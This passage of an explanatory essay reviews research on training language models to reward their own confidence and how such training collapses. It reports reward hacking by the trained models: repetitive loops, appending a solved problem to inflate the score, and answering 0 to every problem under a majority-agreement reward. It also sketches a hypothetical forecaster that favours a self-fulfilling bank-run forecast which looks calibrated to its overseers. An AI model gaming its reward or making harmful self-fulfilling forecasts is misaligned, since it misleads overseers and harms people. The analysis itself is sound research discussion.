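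Part of the improvement has nothing to do with confidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to raise its own confidence increased its average score on five tests from 50.2 to 57.7 per cent, but rewarding it only for putting the answer in the required format raised the score to 52.8 per cent, and so did random rewards. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabeled example and about ten training steps. Such brief training can hardly teach a model much mathematics, so it probably brings out abilities the model already had.

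### What happens with longer training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved, under simplifying assumptions, that three common confidence rewards all reduce entropy. They then followed accuracy over 80 training steps. These are some of their results on MATH500:

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
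| Qwen2.5-3B, entropy | 52.4% | 54.0% | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B, entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

The mathematics model was still improving at step 80, while the instruction-tuned model got worse from the start. For Qwen2.5-3B, the early gain from self-certainty came from formatting. In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, but the number in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289, and then fell to 261 by step 40.

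In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps of training with the entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it used a shorter method but added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 incorrectly, getting −5 instead of −13. *No Free Lunch* attributes such mistakes to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to come at points of high entropy, became rarer during training, so the models reconsidered less often.

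Zhao and colleagues got a better result with self-certainty. In their runs, Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its peak through two passes over the same 7,500 problems, or about 117 steps. The two studies used the same penalty for leaving the original model and almost the same number of sampled answers, so the disagreement probably comes from other settings. Zhao and colleagues' method was also sensitive to settings. With the original settings, a 7-billion-parameter model solved its problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and training collapsed. They fixed this by changing the prompt and lowering the learning rate.

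He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five different rewards and varied the main settings of each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made the answers very short, since every added token lowers that probability. Rewards that average over tokens led to repetition. For example, if an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 tokens of a loop, each with an entropy of 0.01, lowers the average to 0.059 without improving the answer. Searching for the most probable text produces the same two failures, empty outputs and loops, but here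 training builds them into the model, so pure sampling would produce them too.

In one extreme case, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an entropy reward, and after a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. The same model had become less repetitive when trained with self-certainty as the reward. The researchers had predicted the collapse because the model already produced some loops, and the entropy reward favors them.

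A model can also exploit the reward without looping. In another test, Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the model being trained instead of the frozen copy prevented this in their experiment.

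### When every problem gets the same answer

Another reward measures agreement instead of entropy. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training with this reward, a Qwen2.5-3B model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. All of its attempts at each problem gave the same final answer, so it received the full reward both times.

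He et al. found that this kind of collapse depends on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs, training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference with a simple model of N problems that each have two possible answers. The choice of answer depends on one parameter for that problem alone and one that all the problems share, such as a preference for the number 0. Each problem's own parameter gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one gets the signal from every problem. With few problems, each settles on its own answer quickly. With many, they settle slowly, and a small chance imbalance in the shared preference has time to grow and take over. The critical number of problems is about

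N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance and λ is the influence of the shared parameter. F(a) is the strength of the push towards the majority answer at the starting confidence, and F* is its maximum. With three attempts per problem, a model that starts with more than about 79 per cent confidence in its preferred answers never collapses in this way.

Ding then trained a small transformer with the agreement reward. Removing the shared preference prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was less accurate in predicting which runs would collapse, and it underestimated how often they did. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works.

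### Losing variety without a reward for certainty

Text can also lose variety when each new model trains on the output of the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues described this failure in 2024 as model collapse, and Ding distinguishes it from the collapse of a single model under a confidence reward. Chance alone can cause it. Suppose two phrasings are equally common, and each new model learns their frequencies from 100 documents written by the previous model. If 55 of those documents happen to use one phrasing, the next model starts from 0.55, and later models have no tendency to return to 0.50. The probability that two documents use different phrasings shrinks by an average of 1 per cent per generation, from 0.50 to 0.18 after 100 generations. Keeping real data limits the drift. If original documents, split evenly between the phrasings, make up a tenth of every training set, the probability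 settles at about 0.48. Neither phrasing has an advantage in this example, whereas a confidence reward consistently favors whatever is easier to predict.

### Whether the same limits would hold for a forecaster

Training a model to raise its own confidence often improves it before harming it, partly because a penalty keeps the model close to its original version, researchers stop training early, and confident answers in mathematics are often correct. Each of these would give less protection if the model were forecasting outcomes it could influence.

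The penalty is usually β times a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the original one. As in training on preferences, the ideal result is each answer's original probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled. With β at 0.005, a common value, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the penalty allows almost complete certainty. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, removing it lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 15.3 to 8.1 per cent but made little difference in mathematics.

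Now suppose a forecaster can announce either a 5 or a 98 per cent chance of a bank run, and whichever it announces becomes the true chance. The original model announces each half the time. Always announcing 98 per cent raises the expected log score by 0.05, while the penalty at β = 0.005 is only 0.0035, so training would favor the forecast that causes the run. Even if the original model announced 98 per cent only once in a thousand times, switching to it would raise the expected score by about 0.10, with a penalty of 0.035. A much larger β would prevent the switch, but also most of the improvement the training was meant to produce. The penalty depends on how unusual a forecast is for the model, not on how much damage the forecast does.

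Stopping training early works in mathematics because researchers can check the model against known answers and see its accuracy fall. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used a validation set to decide when to stop. But a forecaster of bank runs that always announced a self-fulfilling 98 per cent chance would look well calibrated, since runs would follow about 98 per cent of its forecasts. To catch the problem, someone would have to notice that bank runs had become more common and suspect the forecasts.

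The link between confidence and correctness is useful in mathematics because the answer doesn't depend on what the model believes. Even there, He et al. found that training mostly strengthens existing preferences. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. If a forecast can bring about its own outcome, confidence and correctness will go together even when the outcome is bad, so their agreement doesn't protect against bad outcomes.

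Checks from outside the model are a more promising safeguard. He and colleagues recommend rewards from programs, proof checkers and other tests whose results don't depend on the model's confidence. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes a smaller change, comparing answers to a question with answers to a reworded version. Accuracy stayed stable where ordinary majority voting failed. Rewording would not help with the bank, because a forecaster could give the same self-fulfilling answer to both versions. Waiting to see whether the run happens would not be an independent check either, because the forecast helps cause it.
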